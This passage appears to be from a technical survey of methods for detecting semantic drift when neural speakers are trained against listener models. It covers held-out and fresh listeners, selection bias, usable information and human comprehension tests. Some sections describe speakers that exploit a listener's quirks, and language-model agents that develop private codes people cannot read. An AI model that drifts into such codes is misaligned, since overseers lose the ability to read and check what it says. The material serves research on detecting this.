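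Singh and colleagues trained the speaker on the reward alone, without the listeners' gradients, so hiding a listener's weights doesn't prevent a speaker from adapting to it. A low score can also have a cause other than drift. The second listener had the same weights as the first and the captions were mostly true, yet it did no better than chance because it lacked the information that the captions relied on. Researchers should check that a held-out listener gets the same information as the training listener before they attribute its failure to drift.

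Without the altered pictures, the two listeners would have given identical answers and the reward would always have been zero. An exact copy of the training listener is also useless for testing, because it repeats every misreading the speaker has learned to exploit.

### What makes a listener independent

A held-out listener is useful to the extent that its errors differ from the training listener's. Each way of making the two listeners differ removes a particular kind of shared error.

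| Difference from the training listener | Shared errors that become less likely |
|---|---|
| Random seed | Accidental readings of strings that never occurred in training |
| Training data | Coincidences in one dataset, such as a colour word that nearly always went with one shape |
| Architecture | Weaknesses in the design of the network, such as little sensitivity to word order |
| Pretraining | Associations from the text and pictures that the model first learned from |
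| No role in choosing the speaker | Errors that happened to favour the version that developers kept |

The first two differences are enough to detect crude failures. Wang and colleagues' held-out listeners had the same design as the training listener and learned from the same kind of captions, yet they fully exposed the large-vocabulary speaker's failure. But they would have missed any error that every listener learned from ShapeWorld captions.

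Large models share more, because developers usually start from a pretrained model and fine-tune it. Chaudhuri and Ghosh (2026), in *Bridging Blind Spots With Words*, show how much the choice of model family can matter. To find questions about a scene that nobody could answer from a single camera view, they had two large models, Qwen3-VL-32B and InternVL3.5-38B, separately sort 10,007 questions by whether they need no picture, one view or several. The two models' totals for each group were almost the same, but they agreed on only 60.9% of individual questions. Random sorting in those proportions would have produced about 37% agreement.

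The disagreement affected the results. Chaudhuri and Ghosh compared a model that saw every view with a team in which each speaker saw one view and described it to a listener that saw none. With the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B, the team scored 10.0 points lower than the single model on questions selected by the larger Qwen model, but only 2.2 points lower on those selected by InternVL. They suggest that a model picks questions that are especially hard for its own family. Their results support this only for Qwen, since the smaller InternVL model lost 3.7 and 3.6 points on the two sets. The experiment is about choosing questions, so it is only indirect evidence about reading messages, but it is still a good reason to take the held-out listener from a different family.

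Chaudhuri and Ghosh trained speakers using rewards from a frozen listener that was a copy of the same model. The best method raised accuracy from 28.7% to 35.2%, and its messages averaged 108 words, though the intended limit was 60. Training also helped a second model, but a copy of that model again served as the listener. These results don't show how much of the gain would remain with a different listener.

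In *Learning to Refer from Estimated Listener Gaze*, Wright and Suhr (2026) used versions of the model Molmo as speakers and training listeners, then tested the finished speakers with outside readers, both Qwen2.5-VL and people. One speaker earned a reward whenever an unmodified, frozen Molmo pointed to the right object. People's accuracy rose from 75.2% with the untrained speaker to 86.0% with this one, so training against a frozen listener can produce messages that people understand better.

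A different reward had the opposite effect. It credited only the words up to the moment when Molmo first pointed to the right object, and it produced messages of two words on average. People's accuracy fell by about eight points, to 66.8%. They heard the messages through a speech synthesiser, which may have made such short ones harder to catch, but they reached 92.5% with human descriptions that averaged only 3.4 words. Results from Qwen, a listener from another model family, did not reveal the loss. Qwen did about as well with these messages as with the untrained speaker's on the combined score for accuracy and length that Wright and Suhr report.

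### How selection turns a held-out listener into a training signal

A listener with different data, architecture and pretraining still loses its independence if developers use its scores to decide which speaker to keep. *Pragmatic Inference with a CLIP Listener for Contrastive Captioning* (Fried, Ou and Krojer, 2023) provides unusually direct evidence because people also read the captions. Each caption had to describe one of ten very similar pictures so that a reader could pick it out, and a random guess would be right 10% of the time.

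Their method combines an ordinary captioning model with CLIP, a model pretrained to match pictures with text. At each step it chooses the next word *w* by the score

*L*(target | caption including *w*)<sup>λ</sup> × *C*(*w* | target, caption so far)<sup>1−λ</sup>,

where *L* is CLIP's probability for the target picture and *C* is the captioning model's probability for the word. With λ = 0, the result is an ordinary caption. Higher values give more weight to telling the pictures apart and less to fluency. The method involves no further training, but the risk is the same, since it searches for words that suit CLIP.

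Fried and colleagues knew that captions chosen this way might suit CLIP better than people, so they scored the captions with ALBEF, a model with a different architecture, which they had fine-tuned on human captions for the same task. But they also used ALBEF to set λ, choosing the value that gave the highest ALBEF accuracy on a separate set of pictures.

They did the same for an older method called emitter-suppressor, which doesn't use CLIP. It favors words to which the captioning model assigns high probability for the target and low probability for the distractors, and a separate setting controls how strongly it favors them. For comparison, they also ran it with a weaker setting that made its captions about as fluent as the CLIP method's. Three people then read each caption for 100 sets of pictures.

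| Captions | ALBEF accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 74.2% | 81.7% |
| Captioning model alone | 54.2% | 48.7% |
| CLIP method, setting chosen by ALBEF | 77.3% | 65.7% |
| Emitter-suppressor, setting chosen by ALBEF | 77.5% | 54.0% |
| Emitter-suppressor, setting chosen for fluency | 73.2% | 63.7% |

The two methods score equally well with ALBEF, and both score higher than human writers. People, however, found human captions much easier to understand than either method's, and the CLIP method's captions far easier than emitter-suppressor's. With ALBEF, both methods gained about 23 points over the plain captioning model, but with people the CLIP method gained 17 points and emitter-suppressor gained 5.

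The last two rows show the effect of selection. ALBEF influenced the emitter-suppressor captions only through the choice of one number. Choosing that number for fluency instead lowered ALBEF's accuracy by 4.3 points and raised human accuracy by 9.7 points. With 300 human judgements for each method, the human gain is a little over twice the sampling error, or somewhat less if the three readers of each caption tended to make the same mistakes. Fried and colleagues found the same pattern with a third method, though the human gain was only 2.6 points.

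Selection has this effect because a listener's score depends both on how understandable the messages are and on how well they happen to suit that listener. Suppose people would score 60% on messages from each of ten checkpoints of a speaker, and a listener's scores vary around 60% with a standard deviation of three points. The listener's highest score will average about 64.6%, or about 67.5% with 100 checkpoints. The developers keep the highest-scoring checkpoint and report its score, although people would understand it no better than the rest.

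A second listener reveals the full overstatement only if its errors are independent of the first listener's. If the two listeners' errors have the same spread and a correlation of 0.5, the second will overstate the chosen checkpoint's score by half as much as the first, or 2.3 points when the checkpoint is the best of ten. If the correlation is 1, the second will overstate the score by as much as the first.

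One round of selection may do little harm. But developers usually continue from the checkpoint they kept, try new settings, and pick the best again. Each round favours changes that raise the listener's score, whether or not they help people, and the effects accumulate in the speaker. Many rounds amount to an evolutionary search with that score as its objective, so the listener becomes a source of reward, though a slower one than if it supplied gradients. The same can happen when developers only look at the score and adjust the prompt. Wright and Suhr also chose their hyperparameters using a score of this kind, before any person had read a message, so Qwen may not have been fully held out in their experiment either.

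The remedy is to divide the work among three listeners:

1. The training listener, or an ensemble of them, supplies the reward.
2. A selection listener compares checkpoints and settings. Developers should expect its scores to be too high for the version they choose.
3. A final listener reads the messages once, after the developers have fixed the speaker.

Researchers can still get a drift score from the final listener if they save messages from the starting speaker and every checkpoint, then have the listener score them all in one session at the end. By then, the scores can't affect which version of the speaker they keep.

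If the developers change the speaker after a bad result, the final listener has influenced selection, and the next version needs a new listener. The number of new listeners is limited because there are only so many model families and their pretraining data may overlap. Fried and colleagues used people for the last check, and without them the emitter-suppressor captions would have appeared to be the best.

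## Training a new listener on the agent's own messages

Few independent listeners trained on human language are available, but researchers can always train a new listener on the speaker's own messages. They freeze the trained speaker, show an untrained network each message and what it referred to, and measure how well and how quickly the network learns.

A "fresh" listener could mean either one trained on the agent's messages or a held-out one trained anew on human language. The first kind has no training on human English, so it can only test whether the agent's own language is learnable.

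### From a finished speaker to a learning curve

Li and Bowling (2019), in *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, proposed judging an agent's language by how fast new listeners learn it. A full version of the test has six steps:

1. Fix the speaker's weights.
2. Have the speaker write a message for each of a large number of referents, and store every message with its referent and distractors.
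3. Set some referents aside for testing. If the referents combine properties, set aside whole combinations. The listener might never see a purple star in training, but it should see other purple things and other stars.
4. Train a listener from random weights on the remaining pairs.
5. At regular intervals, test it on the unseen referents and plot its accuracy against the number of examples it has seen.
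6. Repeat with other random starting weights and average the curves. Li and Bowling used 30 listeners.

Li and Bowling had the speaker send its most probable message for each referent. This removes some noise, but agents in use often sample their words. Testing sampled messages as well would catch a private usage that turns up in one message out of ten but may never be the most probable choice.

Three numbers summarise the curve:

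- *Final accuracy* is the level at which the curve flattens out.
- *Examples to threshold* is the number of examples the listener needs to reach an accuracy chosen in advance, such as 85%.
- *Area under the curve* is the average accuracy over a training run of fixed length. It rewards both fast learning and a high final level, but a very long run makes it nearly the same as final accuracy.

### How much the messages tell a listener

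A final accuracy well above chance on unseen referents shows that the messages carry information about the referent. Low accuracy is harder to interpret, because the messages may carry information that the listener can't extract.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, make this distinction precise. An encrypted message contains everything that the original did, and someone with unlimited computing power could recover it, but an ordinary reader learns almost nothing from it. They therefore define information relative to a set *V* of predictors, here the listeners that a given network design allows. If *M* is the message and *R* the referent, the remaining uncertainty is

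*H<sub>V</sub>*(*R* | *M*) = the lowest average of −log₂ *f*(*R* | *M*) that any listener *f* in *V* can achieve,

where *f*(*R* | *M*) is the probability that the listener gives to the correct referent. The usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the message brings:

*I<sub>V</sub>*(*M* → *R*) = *H<sub>V</sub>*(*R*) − *H<sub>V</sub>*(*R* | *M*).

With four equally likely candidates, the uncertainty without a message is 2 bits. If a new listener's average loss on unseen referents is 0.4 bits, the messages carry about 1.6 bits that it can use. The definition uses the best listener in the set, so a poorly trained one will tend to underestimate the usable information. Xu and colleagues also prove a limit on the error from using a finite sample. For typical families of predictors, this limit shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes about four times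 as many messages.

The result depends on the listener as well as on the messages. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) makes the same point about learning systems in general, where the amount of usable information depends on a model's built-in biases and on how complex a function it can represent. Researchers who get a low result should try a larger listener and more examples before they conclude that the speaker's messages contain no information.

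High accuracy doesn't guarantee that every word has a stable meaning either. In *Implicit Repair with Reinforcement Learning in Emergent Communication*, Vital, Sardinha and Melo (2025) trained agents over a channel that hid part of each message. The speakers learned to include enough redundancy for the listener to succeed with what was left. A new listener could do well on such messages while ignoring a word that the speaker uses erratically.

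The task also limits what the test can find. Guo (2019), in *Emergence of Numeric Concepts in Multi-Agent Autonomous Communication*, trained agents to communicate how many objects of each kind were in a set. In one game the listener chose among several sets, and in the other it listed the objects itself. New listeners trained on 80% of the sets could apply the language from the listing game to unseen sets in the choosing game, but the reverse failed. The messages from the choosing game apparently left out information the listener hadn't needed to make its choice.

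Chaabouni, Strub and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication at Scale*, turn this into a general method called ease and transfer learning. They train three new listeners on a fixed speaker's messages for 10,000 steps, using a different task from the one the speaker was trained for. In one experiment, speakers had learned to identify celebrity photographs from among either 16 or 1,024 candidates. On a harder picture-choosing task, new listeners reached 56.3% with messages from the 16-candidate speakers and 83.6% with messages from the 1,024-candidate speakers. When they had to identify the person instead, the figures were 15.5% and 44.0%.

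For attributes such as blond hair or glasses, however, the two groups were close, at 87.0% and 90.1%. One likely reason is that many attributes are easy to guess without any message. For example, most faces have no glasses. A transfer task needs a low chance level to separate good messages from mediocre ones.

### Learning speed and regularity

Li and Bowling compared two languages they had written by hand. Both described 32 objects, each with one of eight colours and one of four shapes, in messages of two letters. In the first language, each letter stood for one colour or one shape. They made the second by shuffling the same 32 messages among the objects, so that "aa" might mean a red circle and "ab" a black square. The two languages carry the same information, since every object has its own message in both, but new listeners learned the first much faster.

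Li and Bowling measured regularity with topographic similarity, the correlation between how different two objects are and how different their messages are. The regular language scored 1.0 and the shuffled ones averaged 0.13. They describe no held-out objects, so their curves show how quickly a listener learns a language, but not whether it can interpret new combinations.

A comparison by Guo, Ren and colleagues (2019), in *The Emergence of Compositional Languages for Numeric Concepts Through Iterated Learning*, added a language that agents had developed themselves. The listener had to find a bag with the right numbers of two kinds of object, up to five of each, among 15 candidates. The three languages were:

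- a *compositional* language, designed by hand, in which each symbol gave the number of one kind of object
- a *holistic* language, made by assigning the compositional messages to bags at random
- an *emergent* language, taken from a pair of agents that had trained together until they always succeeded.

When the listener received the two numbers directly, or saw the objects in a picture, it learned the compositional language in the fewest steps. But when it received the bag as an unordered collection of separate objects, it learned the emergent language faster. Guo had similarly found in his dissertation that new listeners learned eight-symbol emergent messages faster than four-symbol compositional ones.

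A private code can be easier for a network to learn than a language designed by people, so a new listener may learn faster if the speaker drifts from English towards such a code. Faster learning after joint training is therefore not evidence that the speaker has not drifted from English.

*Emergent Language Generalization and Acquisition Speed are not tied to Compositionality* (Kharitonov and Baroni, 2020) shows that slow learning doesn't prove that a code is irregular. In its experiment, a speaker had to convey two numbers, each with 31 possible values. In the plain code, the speaker sent the numbers themselves. In the mixed code, it sent their difference and their sum, wrapping around at 31, so 5 and 3 became 2 and 8. The mixed code is perfectly regular, but the listener needs both symbols to work out either number. The table shows how many passes through the training data one type of listener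 needed to reach perfect training accuracy, and its accuracy on unseen pairs.

| What the listener had to produce | Plain code | Mixed code |
|---|---|---|
| The two original numbers | 5.3 passes, 97% on unseen pairs | 20.1 passes, 8% on unseen pairs |
| Their difference and sum | 20.1 passes, 6% on unseen pairs | 5.5 passes, 97% on unseen pairs |

Each code was easy to learn only when its symbols matched the required answers. The learning curve measures how well a code fits a task and a network, so slow learning means little on its own. Researchers should compare the speaker before and after joint training, using the same task, network and training settings.

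How closely learning speed tracks a language's regularity also depends on the new listener's network, so a test with only one kind of listener could easily misjudge how regular a code is. In *Compositionality and Generalization in Emergent Languages* (2020), 30 pairs of agents developed languages in a game with two attributes of 100 values each. New listeners then learned only the languages of the pairs that had reached at least 80% accuracy on unseen combinations. For listeners of the original design, the correlation between a language's regularity and how fast they learned it was about 0.87. It fell to about 0.7 for a smaller network of the same type and to about 0.35 for a different type that read the whole message at once.

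*Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication* (Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues, 2026) found that languages were easier to learn when members of a population more often chose the same symbol for the same scene. A listener trained on pooled messages from several agents may therefore learn slowly because the agents disagree, even if each of them is consistent. Training a separate listener for each speaker avoids this.

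### Why a consistent swap leaves no trace

If a speaker swaps "red" and "blue" in every message and changes nothing else, a new listener will learn the altered language exactly as easily as the original.

An untrained listener represents each word by a list of random numbers, drawn in the same way for every word. Take any such listener and exchange its numbers for "red" and "blue". It will now react to the swapped messages precisely as it would have reacted to the original ones. Its first error is the same, so its first update is the same apart from the exchange, and so is every later update. For each possible learning curve with English there is an identical and equally probable curve with the swapped language. Averaging over more random starts will never reveal a difference. (This assumes that the network reads each of the two words as one unit, which is usual for common words.)

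The argument applies to any one-to-one exchange of words across the whole vocabulary. It is also why a new listener reached 100% with both the English and the reversed speaker in the two-button signalling game.

The test does detect inconsistent changes. If "red" means blue for circles but still means red for squares, the listener has to learn an exception, which takes more examples. If "red" comes to mean either colour, information is lost and final accuracy falls whenever colour matters. But a new listener does as well with a consistent new code as with English, so the test misses that kind of change.

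The test misses private meanings of true sentences in the same way. If the speaker regularly uses "Mike has a hat" to indicate the darker of two pictures, a new listener can learn that habit from the examples.

In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) studied messages between large language model agents. One agent saw an imaginary alien's symptoms, another had the treatment instructions, and every character they sent used up time. With a tight limit and a chance to discuss their messages between rounds, agents running on strong models developed abbreviated codes. The messages' average perplexity, which measures how unexpected a text is to an English language model, was about 1,700, compared with about 320 when agents had plenty of time and no discussions. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues describe the resulting languages as incomprehensible to humans.

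Newcomers nevertheless learned these languages from records of earlier messages and actions, without seeing the discussions where the agents agreed on the terms. Even weaker models that had failed to develop their own code could learn an existing one. This differs slightly from the standard test because the newcomers already knew English and could ask their partner what a term meant. But it clearly shows that a language another agent can learn isn't necessarily one a person can read.

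### Starting from human-language weights

A listener that already knows English can reveal the swap, because it has something to unlearn. In this variant, often called a warm start, researchers take a listener trained on human language and make two copies. They train one copy on messages from the speaker as it was before reward training, and the other on messages from the finished speaker. They then compare two numbers:

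- *First accuracy* is the listener's accuracy before it has seen any of the speaker's messages. This is the same measurement as in the frozen-listener test.
- *Relearning cost* is the number of examples that the listener needs to reach the chosen threshold.

In an invented example, a listener chooses among four candidates, so chance is 25%. During reward training, the speaker swaps "red" and "blue" everywhere, and 30% of the test items depend on one of those words. The English-trained listener gets 90% of the starting speaker's messages right. With the finished speaker, it still gets 90% on the unaffected items but only 10% on the others, because the swapped word usually points to a distractor. Its overall accuracy with the finished speaker is therefore 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10%, or 66%.

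| Examples seen | Random start, speaker before | Random start, speaker after | Warm start, speaker before | Warm start, speaker after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 25% | 90% | 66% |
| 200 | 55% | 54% | 90% | 78% |
| 400 | 72% | 73% | 91% | 85% |
| 600 | 82% | 82% | 91% | 88% |
| 800 | 88% | 87% | 92% | 90% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 90% | 92% | 91% |

The two curves from random weights differ only by noise. They reach 85% after about 700 and 720 examples, and the areas under them are 70.9% and 70.7%. A listener with a warm start is above 85% from the beginning for the old speaker but needs 400 examples to reach 85% for the new one, and the area under the curve falls from 91.0% to 83.9%.

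A frozen listener would have found the 24-point drop in first accuracy, but the rest of the curve helps to explain it. If the speaker had stopped mentioning red and blue, the listener would have had to guess on the affected items, and first accuracy would have been 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 25%, or about 70%. That is close to the observed 66%, but accuracy would then have stayed low, because training on the messages could not restore the missing colours. Whether the curve recovers therefore indicates whether the information is still in the messages under different meanings or has been lost.

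Researchers can look for the affected words by calculating the information in single messages. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) describes a per-item version of usable information, which is negative when the model would have predicted better without the input. The same calculation works for any listener. With four candidates, a message that leads the English-trained listener to give the referent a probability of 2% is worth log₂(0.02 / 0.25), or −3.6 bits. If a listener trained on the speaker's messages gives the referent 90%, the same message is worth +1.8 bits. Messages with a large gap between the two values are the ones to read first.

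A listener that starts with low accuracy and then improves may be learning correct words it didn't know, so its recovery doesn't prove drift. Training another copy on messages that people wrote about the same items shows how much training ordinary English would require. The amount of training needed also depends heavily on the settings and the model. A high learning rate can overwrite the English meanings in a few updates, and a large language model may learn a swapped meaning from a handful of examples. In those cases the listener will need almost no training even after a serious change, so its initial accuracy is the safer measure.

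*Linking Emergent and Natural Languages via Corpus Transfer* (2022) samples messages from a trained speaker and studies what carries over from them to human language. With a warm start, the drift test works in the opposite direction. It starts with human language and measures how much a listener has to change.

### Replacing listeners during training

A speaker can adapt only to things that affect its training or selection. In the test described above, the speaker's weights are final before the new listener exists, so the speaker can't have adapted to that listener's particular biases. However, it may still have learned a code that suits every network of a certain design. If developers revise the speaker after looking at the test's learning curves, they are also selecting for messages that produce good curves.

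Some training methods deliberately replace the listener at intervals, which limits how far the speaker and any one listener can adapt to each other. Li and Bowling brought in an untrained listener every 6,000 steps, so the speaker worked with 50 listeners over 300,000 steps. They compared this speaker with one that kept the same listener throughout. Both ended with a success rate of around 97%, but new listeners learned the language faster when it came from the speaker whose listeners had been replaced. The other speaker's language became harder to teach as training continued, as would be expected from co-adaptation.

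Replacement also made the languages more regular. The table gives the average topographic similarity at the end of training.

| Listeners training with the speaker | Replacement | Topographic similarity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Never | 0.51 |
| 1 | Every 6,000 steps | 0.59 |
| 2 | Never | 0.53 |
| 2 | One at a time | 0.57 |
| 2 | Both together | 0.59 |
| 10 | One at a time | about 0.56 |
| 10 | All together | 0.59 |

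Li and Bowling had expected a varied group of listeners to help, but gradually replacing listeners in a group of ten worked less well than replacing a speaker's only listener. They attribute this to the speaker changing its language only when communication breaks down. Replacing its only listener cut success to 20%, the chance level, while replacing one of ten cut it only to about 82%. The training objective included a bonus for varying the messages, which had more influence when rewards were low. The speaker then tried new messages, and those that an untrained listener learned quickly earned rewards first. In line with this account, the variety of the speaker's messages rose sharply after each replacement when it had one or two listeners, but not when listeners in a group of ten were gradually replaced. When Li and Bowling halved the bonus, the speaker explored too little for replacement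 to show its effect.

After this training, another untrained listener of the same design is no longer an independent test, because the speaker has already adapted to 50 like it and was trained partly to make its messages easy to learn. If the new listener learns quickly, that mainly confirms that the training worked.

It also doesn't show whether words keep their English meanings. One of the most regular languages in the experiment used "hg" for a blue square and "hd" for a blue star, with "h" for blue throughout. These agents began with meaningless letters, but a speaker that began with English would be under no more pressure to keep it, since a randomly initialised listener can learn that "red" means blue as quickly as it can learn that "blue" does.

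A similar problem arises when a newcomer joins a group that is still learning, because the older agents may adapt to the newcomer while it learns from them. In *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025), three agents learned to communicate almost perfectly, and the population converged again after a fourth joined. If the older agents could still change, this recovery doesn't show how easy their original language was to learn. Freezing them before adding the fourth would separate the newcomer's learning from their adaptation.

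Developers could instead start each replacement listener from weights trained on human language. The speaker would then get more reward after each replacement if it used words as people do, which might help preserve their meanings. But such a listener's initial accuracy would be part of the reward, so the final warm-start test would need to start from a held-out listener.

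## Testing whether people understand the messages

The most direct test for semantic drift is a human comprehension test, in which people take the listener's place in the reference game. Their score is the share of referents they pick correctly.

### Comprehension, fluency and preference

In most human evaluations of generated text, people rate a text or say which of two they prefer, rather than show whether they understand it. *Natural Language Generation from Visual Events* (2025), a survey, concludes that existing evaluation methods mainly target general qualities such as fluency, relevance and similarity to reference texts.

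If a speaker has swapped "red" and "blue", it will describe a man in a blue jacket as "a man in a red jacket". A rater who sees only the sentence has no reason to mark it down. If raters also see the man, they may notice the wrong colour but still prefer the sentence to a clumsy one that gets the colour right. Seeing him also gives away the answer, so they can't judge whether the message would have let anyone pick him out.

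In *RefCaptioner* (2026), three expert researchers ranked video captions from five systems without knowing which system wrote each one. Their preferences depended on the captions' structure and wording as well as on whether the captions were linked to the right reference pictures.

*Cooperative Image Captioning* (Vered, Oren and colleagues, 2019) reports both a comprehension test and a preference test. In the comprehension test, people read a caption and chose between two similar pictures, with instructions to ignore broken English. In the preference test, people saw one picture with two captions and chose the better written one, paying attention to grammar and repetition. One speaker's captions scored 9% below a reference speaker's for naturalness, yet readers found the right picture slightly more often with them (72% against 69%). This is only weak evidence that the two measures can disagree,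 because the three-point difference is within sampling error and the two tests used differently tuned versions of the speakers.

### Candidates and answers

The choice of distractors determines which changes of meaning the test can detect. If the speaker calls a blue car red and the distractors are a dog and a boat, every reader will still find the car. If the distractors include a red car, readers will pick that one instead. Readers should see the same distractors the speaker saw when it wrote the message, if it saw any, because a private meaning may depend on them.

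Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning*, made their test hard by showing each target with the nine pictures most similar to it, excluding near duplicates. Every distractor resembles the target but not necessarily the other distractors, so a reader who ignored the caption and picked the most typical picture might beat the 10% chance level. Showing some readers the pictures without a caption would measure how often they pick the target anyway. Such a baseline is also necessary when people click on a spot in a photograph, as they did for Wright and Suhr, because a random click hits an object that fills a tenth of the photograph 10% of the time.

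Researchers can require readers to choose one of the candidates or allow them to answer "I cannot tell". The following invented example has two speakers, each with 100 messages and two candidates per message.

| | Speaker A | Speaker B |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that identify the referent | 40 | 70 |
| Messages that fit both candidates | 60 | 0 |
| Messages that point to the distractor | 0 | 30 |
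| Accuracy when readers must choose | 70% | 70% |
| Right / "I cannot tell" / wrong, with the option | 40 / 60 / 0 | 70 / 0 / 30 |

When readers must choose, half of their guesses about A's vague messages are right, and the two speakers look the same. Giving readers the extra option of not choosing makes it possible to distinguish A's vague messages from B's misleading ones.

If readers are allowed to decline to answer, their scores depend on temperament, because some people give up sooner than others. A good compromise is to require a choice and then ask how confident the reader is. Confident wrong answers suggest a changed meaning, while hesitant ones suggest vagueness. Vered and colleagues and Dessì and colleagues both told readers to pick the best fit even when unsure, so their accuracy figures alone don't separate vague captions from misleading ones.

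### Readers and controls

Online workers sometimes click at random. Vered and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a test of ten example tasks. Dessì and colleagues hid five very easy items among every 100 and discarded the data of anyone who got more than one wrong. A person guessing among ten pictures would pass that check fewer than 1 time in 2,000. With only two pictures per item, a guesser would pass 19% of the time, and ten easy items would be needed to reduce this to about 1%.

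The easy items should use messages that people wrote, as in Dessì and colleagues' study. If the agent wrote the messages, the check would keep the readers who happen to understand its code and remove those who don't.

Several people should read each message, since one reader may be careless or know an unusual word. We can estimate how often a single reader would succeed by averaging their accuracy. A majority vote gives a higher number whenever most readers are right. If each of five readers is right 64% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 75% of the time. Vered and colleagues had five readers per caption. They describe their figures as majority votes in one place and as average accuracy in another, so the 75% for their best speaker could be either. Wright and Suhr counted a message as understood when at least two of three people clicked on the right object.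 All three agreed on 77.4% of the items.

Readers shouldn't know which system wrote a message, because they may try harder to understand a person than a machine. Dessì and colleagues shuffled human and machine captions and told readers only that some might be machine-generated.

### Human results for trained captioners

Vered and colleagues trained a speaker and a listener together, which makes drift more likely, and tried to prevent it by also rewarding captions that resembled human ones. In their improved version, the listener sometimes received the speaker's probabilities for each word instead of the chosen words. They compared these speakers with one that Luo and colleagues had trained with a frozen listener. Dessì and colleagues started with ClipCap, a captioner trained on captions from the web, and rewarded it when a frozen CLIP model could pick out the target picture from its caption.

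To compare a test with two pictures and one with ten, suppose that readers either understand a caption or guess. If accuracy is *a* and chance is *c*, the share of captions they understand is

(*a* − *c*) / (1 − *c*).

| Captions | Candidates | Human accuracy | Share understood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by people | 2 | 85% | 70% |
| Trained with a frozen listener | 2 | 72% | 44% |
| Joint training | 2 | 69% | 38% |
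| Joint training, improved version | 2 | 75% | 50% |
| Written by people | 10 | 42.8% | 36% |
| ClipCap before reward training | 10 | 36.2% | 29% |
| ClipCap after reward training | 10 | 47.6% | 42% |

The formula puts the two tests on one scale only roughly, because it treats every error as an unlucky guess. In the invented example, it would give 40% for both speakers, although B's messages are clear 70% of the time.

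In the test with two pictures, the improved speaker beat the speaker trained with a frozen listener by three points, which is less than the sampling error of the difference, about 3.5 points. The gap was much larger with machine listeners. When Vered and colleagues matched the two methods for similarity to human captions, the listener ranked the right picture in its top ten out of 5,000 for 86.3% of the improved speaker's captions and 55.8% of the other's. The tasks differ too much in difficulty to compare directly, but some of the machine gain probably came from the listener adjusting to its speaker. Vered and colleagues also froze Luo and colleagues' speaker and trained only the listener on its captions. The listener's top-ten rate rose from 74.6% to 81.8%, although the captions were no different for a human reader.

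Vered and colleagues did not test people on captions their speaker produced before joint training, so their human results can't yield a drift score. Dessì and colleagues tested people on ClipCap's captions from both before and after reward training, which gives a drift score of 36.2 − 47.6, or −11.4 points. The captions became easier for people to understand. Yet ClipCap's score on CIDEr, a measure of overlap with human captions, fell from 87.2 to 55.3, so anyone relying on overlap would have concluded that its language had deteriorated.

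The human captions in this test did worse than the trained captioner's because nobody had written them to identify a picture. They came from descriptions attached to pictures on web pages, with the names of people and places replaced by general terms. One read "digital art selected for the #", where the trained captioner wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". Human messages show how high a score could go only if their writers had the same task and saw the same candidates. The people who wrote the standard captions for Vered and colleagues' pictures did not have that task either, so people could probably score higher than the 85%.

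Accuracy also doesn't measure how much effort a message takes to understand. Wright and Suhr timed their listeners from the start of the spoken message. A speaker that averaged 24.4 words per message led people to the right object 85.0% of the time, after 11.3 seconds on average. Another averaged 9.5 words and got 80.0% in 7.0 seconds. They had trained this second speaker with a model that predicts where a person looks after each word, and rewarded it if the predicted gaze landed on the object at any point. Listeners took 3.9 seconds with human descriptions. Much of the difference is the time it takes to hear a longer message. The times are still useful because a speaker can raise its accuracy by adding details, including some that would compensate for a word whose meaning has changed.

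### A game with questions and feedback

In *Evaluating Visual Conversational Agents via Cooperative Human-AI Games*, Chattopadhyay, Yadav and colleagues (2017) let people ask an agent questions, whereas people in the tests above read one message and answered. In their game, GuessWhich, a person reads a short caption of a secret picture, asks the agent nine questions about the picture, and then clicks on pictures in a pool until they find the right one.

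One version of the agent had only learned to imitate people's answers. The other had learned this too, and had then trained by reinforcement learning with a machine that asked the questions. Das and colleagues had found that such training made pairs of machines much better at the game. But people needed an average of 6.86 guesses with the first version and 7.19 with the second, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.44). Chattopadhyay and colleagues conclude that an agent's improvement with other machines does not seem to predict improvement with people.

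Their own results with machine questioners suggest a simpler explanation.

| Who asks the questions | Guesses, imitation-trained agent | Guesses, reinforcement-trained agent |
|---|---|---|
| People | 6.9 | 7.2 |
| Imitation-trained machine | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Reinforcement-trained machine | 4.7 | 4.7 |

Reinforcement training of the answering agent made little difference to machine questioners either. Nearly all the improvement came from training the questioner, which people replaced in GuessWhich. The game therefore provides no clear evidence that training made the agent's answers harder for people to understand, though the confidence intervals don't rule out a loss of about one guess.

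Letting players ask questions also makes the result harder to interpret as a test of meaning, because a player who finds an answer odd can ask again in other words, and good questions can make up for an agent's poor answers. Chattopadhyay and colleagues analysed only players who finished all ten games, 76.7% of those who started. If the players who understood the agent least were the most likely to quit, the reported scores are better than they would have been had everyone finished.

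The most serious problem for a drift test is the feedback. Players keep clicking until the game confirms the right picture, so by the end of every game they have seen what the agent's answers referred to. Chattopadhyay and colleagues worried that players would carry this knowledge into later games, so they limited each player to ten games.

### How readers learn an agent's habits

People can learn such habits quickly. In *It Takes Two to Tango*, Chandrasekaran, Yadav and colleagues (2017) asked people to predict either a model's exact answer to a question about a photograph or whether its answer would be right. After seeing just 50 examples of the model's behaviour, people without special training predicted both better. Showing them the model's confidence, or maps of the parts of the picture it had attended to, did not help.

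The model had regular quirks. For example, it might name the main colour of the whole picture when asked for the colour of a small object, such as a soda can. A reader who has noticed this can take "blue" to mean a mostly blue picture, and a comprehension test should expose this kind of private reading. Chandrasekaran and colleagues had people predict answers from pictures, whereas in a comprehension test people infer pictures from messages. The researchers expected the skill to carry over but did not test it.

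In the invented example of a speaker that swapped "red" and "blue", the English-trained listener's accuracy fell from 90% to 66%. If human readers also began at 66% but worked out the swap halfway through a test of 100 messages, they would score 90% on the second half and 78% overall. The test would then measure only half of the drift, even though the speaker used the same language throughout.

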